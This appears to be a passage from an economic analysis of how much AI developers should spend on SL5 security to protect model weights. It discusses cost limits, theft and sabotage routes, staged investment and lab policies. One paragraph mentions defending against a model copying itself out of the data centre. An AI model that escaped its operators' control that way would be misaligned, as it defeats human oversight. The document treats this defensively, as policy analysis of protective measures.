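If the 37% limit applied to SL5, a company could justify spending $15 billion only if its expected loss were at least $41 billion. People still use the limit this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, applies it to controls on AI agents and concludes that an organisation should spend no more than a third of the expected harm.

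### Where the 37% limit fails

The limit depends on more than diminishing returns. *SECAdvisor* (2023) describes a proof that the limit holds when the risk curve is "log-convex", meaning that each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. Some kinds of protection don't meet this condition.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered threats that a company can eliminate for a fixed sum. He found cases within Gordon and Loeb's assumptions where the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a condition on how smoothly risk falls with spending, it approached 100%. For example, if spending $45 billion would reduce a $50 billion expected loss to zero at a nearly constant rate, each dollar would prevent about $1.11 of loss, so the company should spend the whole $45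 billion.

SL5 may depart from the model even further, because an attacker can choose the least protected route. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success through the chips, 40% through the staff and 30% through the building, and tries only the most promising one. The company can cut any of the three to 5%. Securing the chips first lowers the overall risk by only 10 points, because the attacker turns to the staff. Securing the staff lowers it by another 10 points, and then securing the building lowers it by 25, from 30% to 5%.

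With a $100 billion loss, the three measures prevent $10 billion, $10 billion and $25 billion of expected loss, so the third is the most valuable. If the first two cost $5 billion each and the third costs $20 billion, the company does best by buying all three. It then spends $30 billion, which is 60% of the original $50 billion expected loss.

The best level of spending can also change when the attacker responds to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models the attacker as a rational investor and finds that the defender may do best by spending up to the full potential loss. Its results suggest that Gordon and Loeb's model generally sets protection too low when the attacker has goals and a budget.

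In practice, a company can also get less from its budget than the model predicts. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the 37% limit assumes the company finds the best set of measures for every sum it might spend. A company that bought expensive casings but left its network open would be far from the best set.

The limit is therefore useful for spending a company can increase gradually, such as extra inspections, but it isn't a reliable cap on SL5 spending. The company should apply the basic test to complete packages, since half a package may achieve very little.

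### What makes protection less valuable

Stolen weights lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally good model. Epoch AI put open models about four months behind the frontier in May 2026. IFP (2026), in a proposal about connecting data centres to the power grid, also puts open and Chinese models only a few months behind on average.

Suppose being the only company with a new model is worth $2 billion a month at first, and this advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over four months. It is worth $4 billion in total, so a single theft on the day of release can cost the company at most that much in lost sales, and a later theft would cost less.

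But secure hardware protects every model the company trains on it. If the company releases a new model every four months for four years, the 12 advantages are worth $48 billion. An attacker who hid a modified part in the cluster might steal all 12 models. An estimate based on the loss of one model would then be far too low.

A four-month gap between released models may also understate the lead of a company that keeps its best model for its own use, because outsiders can't compare that model with others.

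People can leak the knowledge needed to train a similar model even if nobody can copy the weights. Brundage notes that an engineer can remember a training method, explain it in a sentence or two and take it to a new employer. Thiergart told her audience that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code, and that a Google engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design. If a rival could use leaked methods to build an equivalent model in six months, stealing the weights would save it only those six months.

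Brundage accepts that companies probably can't protect most of these secrets at a reasonable cost. He still favours protecting the weights, because training methods are valuable only to someone with enough computing power to use them, and governments can control computing hardware more easily than ideas.

A rival can also train its own model on a protected model's answers to customers, a method called distillation. The copy may not be as good as the original. Some people suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of building its R1 model partly this way, and Brundage notes that R1 performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

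Attackers may find an easier route through another company. Ladish describes how China obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and using that access to reach others. An AI developer could create a similar weakness by training a model in an SL5 cluster and then giving a copy to a cloud company with ordinary security. The expensive cluster would protect the model during training, but a thief could later steal the copy from the cloud company.

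### What makes protection more valuable

A rival that has caught up has less reason to steal the weights but may have more reason to damage them. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply as AI begins to do most AI research. When two countries are level, a few weeks of damage could decide which pulls ahead, and she thinks the other might never catch up.

An attacker could sabotage a training run so that the model performed slightly worse, and the developer might spend months and billions of dollars before finding the cause. Preventing this doesn't become less valuable when open models improve, because the developer still needs its own cluster to work. SL5 features such as signed code and checks on each accelerator make it harder to alter a run, although they don't stop someone from cutting the power.

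Theft would also do more damage if the stolen model could automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers the company sells. They cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. A thief would get the equivalent of a large research staff and could use it to improve the stolen model.

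A lead of a few months would matter more if AI sped up AI research. One guess, published in the newsletter ailabwatch, is that if AI made a developer's employees ten times faster, overall progress would be about three times faster, because research also needs computing power. At that speed, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as a year does today.

That lead can also give a developer time for safety work. ailabwatch argues that a developer whose models are easy to steal can't put much effort into safety without being overtaken. Ladish adds that a government desperate enough to steal a model is unlikely to use it cautiously. If they are right, theft does harm even when the original developer behaves responsibly.

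SL5 could also help stop a model from copying itself out of the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such a model, though their draft doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at it. An estimator should add this benefit to the loss avoided, though software isolation might provide some of it at much lower cost.

### Cheaper ways to start

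Short of full SL5, a company can protect fewer machines, protect a finished model first, or pay for research now and build later.

A company can protect fewer machines by reserving SL5 for clusters that hold "covered models", which the SL5 draft defines as models that have passed a capability threshold set by the company. If a company has five gigawatts of computing but trains covered models on only one, protection costs about $15 billion under middle assumptions instead of $75 billion. The saving disappears if engineers later copy the weights to the clusters that make up the other four gigawatts.

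Securing inference first is cheaper still. A 10-megawatt site would cost about $400 million at the reference price, and even if protection doubled that cost, it would add another $400 million. Such a site could run a valuable model for a small group of researchers or officials, but not for millions of customers.

The benefit of a secure inference site depends on how long the model spends outside it. Suppose a model is in training for three months and in use for twelve, and an attacker has a 3% chance of stealing it each month. The total risk of theft is about 37%. A perfectly secure inference site would leave only the risk during training, which is about 9%. This assumes that the company keeps no other copies and that training is no riskier per month than use.

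Research is the cheapest step. About $0.2 billion would cover a confidential training run on eight racks, a design for a shielded hall, and the high end of Petrie and Aarne's budget for developing security hardware. This research wouldn't protect any weights by itself, but it could make protection available sooner.

*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes work that treats security spending as a real option, meaning a payment that gives the company the right to take a further step later. The option has value because the company will know more by then. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) notes that Gordon and Loeb's original model leaves out timing. In the newer model, protection also loses value as technology changes, which is another reason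 not to buy it long before it's needed.

But a company can't postpone the whole cost. Under the middle assumptions for the reference cluster, about $9 billion of it comes before activation, for protected chips, casings, the shielded building, suppliers and a later opening. Activating SL5 would then cost about $8 billion, including $6 billion for protected compute to make up for slower training and $2 billion for three months offline.

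The best choice depends on the chance that the cluster will train a model that needs SL5. Suppose the theft of such a model would cause a $200 billion loss, the theft of any other model would cause a $10 billion loss, and SL5 cuts the risk of theft by 30 percentage points. Full protection is then worth $60 billion for a model that needs SL5 and $3 billion for any other. A company that has only done research must build protection into its next cluster for $15 billion, and it gets half the benefit because the protection arrives late. Preparing a cluster in advance provides the full $60 billion benefit if the cluster needs SL5 and no benefit if it doesn't.

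| Chance that the cluster will need SL5 | Research only | Prepare, activate if needed | Full SL5 from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **+$1.3 billion** | −$3.8 billion | −$6.3 billion |
| 40% | +$5.8 billion | **+$11.8 billion** | +$10.8 billion |
| 80% | +$11.8 billion | +$32.6 billion | **+$33.6 billion** |

The figures are average net benefits, with the best choice in bold. Preparing becomes better than research alone at about 24%, and full SL5 becomes better than preparing at about 60%. Different losses would change these thresholds but not the order of the steps.

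### When to take the next step

The company should start each step when a forecast of its models' abilities shows that the step is worth its cost, and early enough to finish before the protection is needed. With the numbers above, the rule would be as follows.

1. Pay for research and testing now, while applying ordinary strict security to every model.
2. Open a small secure inference site when the expected loss from stealing a finished model exceeds the cost of the site by enough to cover the remaining risk during training.
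3. Order protected chips and a shielded hall for a new cluster when it has at least a 24% chance of training a model that needs SL5.
4. Build full SL5 from the start if that chance is above 60%. In a prepared cluster, start activation at least six months before the company expects to train such a model.

The ability to automate AI research is a sensible trigger for the last two steps, because it makes both theft and sabotage more harmful. Companies should measure this ability with tests on real research tasks and set the threshold in advance, when they are under less pressure to explain away a result.

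Long lead times mean the third step has to come earlier. A chip redesign takes one to four years, so a company that ordered one at the end of 2026 would have it between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. If the company expects automated researchers in 2028, it can't wait for better evidence before ordering. ailabwatch suggests concentrating now on security work that AI won't be able to speed up much. Construction and chip manufacturing fit that description better than writing software.

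### The arguments over SL5

The SL5 Task Force and Nevo want preparation to start early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, AI research will become automated before anyone reaches SL5. Nevo argues in a proposal for IFP that the United States would be years from protecting its models if it suddenly needed to. He adds that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to deploy them immediately.

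This is a good argument for research, but a weaker one for a full-size prepared cluster, which costs billions of dollars before anyone activates SL5. The preparation is also wasted if the company refuses to activate SL5 when it is needed, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to wait another month.

Brundage wrote that no leading developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of AI model, so a company couldn't accept a 50% slowdown or rules that drove its researchers to a competitor. Some traditional security measures could destroy the advantage they were supposed to protect. For example, requiring a US security clearance would exclude many non-citizens these companies depend on.

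He proposes protecting the most important weights, which most researchers don't need to access directly, and developing the tools jointly so that each company pays less. The 13% slowdown measured on eight Blackwell accelerators is well below 50%, but it doesn't include the effect of strict rules on researchers, which could be larger.

Brundage aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than building one. Sceptics doubt that any of these measures would stop a leading state. They can point to the theft of millions of security clearance records from the US government, and to the sabotage of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant despite serious efforts to secure it. Brundage replies that some defences do hold. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, and companies routinely protect the secret keys that keep internet payments safe.

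SL5 could be worth buying even if a sceptic is mostly right about it. Suppose it lowered the risk of theft only from 90% to 80%. If a theft would cause a $100 billion loss, SL5 would reduce the expected loss by $10 billion, which is less than its $15 billion cost. If the loss would be $500 billion, the reduction would be $50 billion. The sceptic would be right to reject SL5 only if it made almost no difference to the risk or if the loss were fairly small.

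A different objection is that better security could make racing to build powerful AI more attractive. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical world where anyone can steal any model. Companies would have little reason to spend billions on training, so they wouldn't race. If theft were impossible, however, the first to build a very powerful AI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge.

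The post also contains evidence against its own argument. Investors had put $40 billion into OpenAI even though states could probably steal its models, so the risk of theft evidently wasn't discouraging them much. Weak security can also encourage racing, because a developer that expects a rival to steal its latest model has a strong reason not to slow down. The post leaves out the misuse of stolen models, and it acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

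Nobody knows which effect is larger. If better security raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it would add $10 billion in expected losses, two-thirds of the cost of protecting the reference cluster. Agreements to limit the race would reduce this risk, and they would be easier to keep if countries couldn't gain by stealing each other's models.

### Who should pay

A company that buys SL5 pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose SL5 costs $15 billion and cuts the risk by 30 percentage points, and the loss would be $20 billion for the company and $80 billion for everyone else. The protection is then worth $6 billion to the company and $24 billion to everyone else. The total benefit is twice the cost, but the company wouldn't buy SL5 unless others contributed at least $9 billion.

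Economists call the harm to others an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) says externalities can lead rational private companies to underinvest in cybersecurity. Gordon and Loeb later extended their model to include externalities. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the loss in the extended model is the sum of the private and external costs. Under the original assumptions, the 37% limit applies to that larger total.

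Ladish warned in 2024 that companies willing to pay for SL5 would fall behind those that weren't. He guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said this estimate wasn't well calibrated. The middle estimate for the reference cluster is similar, at 27% of the cost of a protected cluster, but it covers mainly hardware and buildings, while his covers the whole company.

A legal requirement to meet SL5 would make every domestic competitor pay for it, so none would gain an advantage by refusing. It wouldn't bind foreign companies, and it could shut out smaller developers if it applied to models that don't need that level of security.

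Governments could pay for shared research, since one company's spending on a better casing or chip design helps its competitors too. Brundage suggests tax credits for chip companies that speed up confidential computing, and a commitment to consider these features when awarding government contracts. Buyers would still pay for casings and buildings.

They could also offer non-cash incentives. Thiergart proposes cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given security level. IFP wants regulators to connect data centres to the grid sooner if they meet security standards and can reduce their power use when the grid is under strain. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, opening a gigawatt site one year earlier is worth about $5.4 billion, more than a third of the middle cost of SL5. IFP's proposed security standards cover the systems that control a site's power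 use, so regulators would have to add requirements to protect model weights.

For the most dangerous models, a government could own the secure site and let companies operate it, as Nevo proposes. Ladish also favours a partnership, because he thinks governments have the best attackers to test a site and technology companies have most of the best defenders. But he worries about giving a government exclusive control of such a powerful technology, so the partnership would need rules on who may use the models and outside checks on whether officials follow them.

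### What developers have promised

The main developers' published policies don't commit them to SL5. ailabwatch reviewed earlier versions and found that they generally aimed for SL3 or SL4, even for powerful AI.

Google DeepMind recommended protection ranging from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. OpenAI described a "High" security standard in general terms and promised to define a "Critical" one later. Anthropic had the most ambitious goal, to protect its most advanced models from theft by states, but hadn't specified how.

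All three policies accounted for what competitors might do. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI disclosed the change and stayed more protective than that developer. DeepMind said its measures would reduce the risk to society only if other companies provided similar protection. Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. According to Semafor, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

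These clauses are understandable, since one company's restraint achieves less if another company's model is easy to steal. But they also let each company wait for the others. ailabwatch adds that a company can't easily prove how secure it is, so its competitors may suspect it of cutting corners even when it isn't. Remote attestation could show an outside auditor which code the accelerators are running, but the auditor would still have to inspect the building, the suppliers and the vetting of staff.
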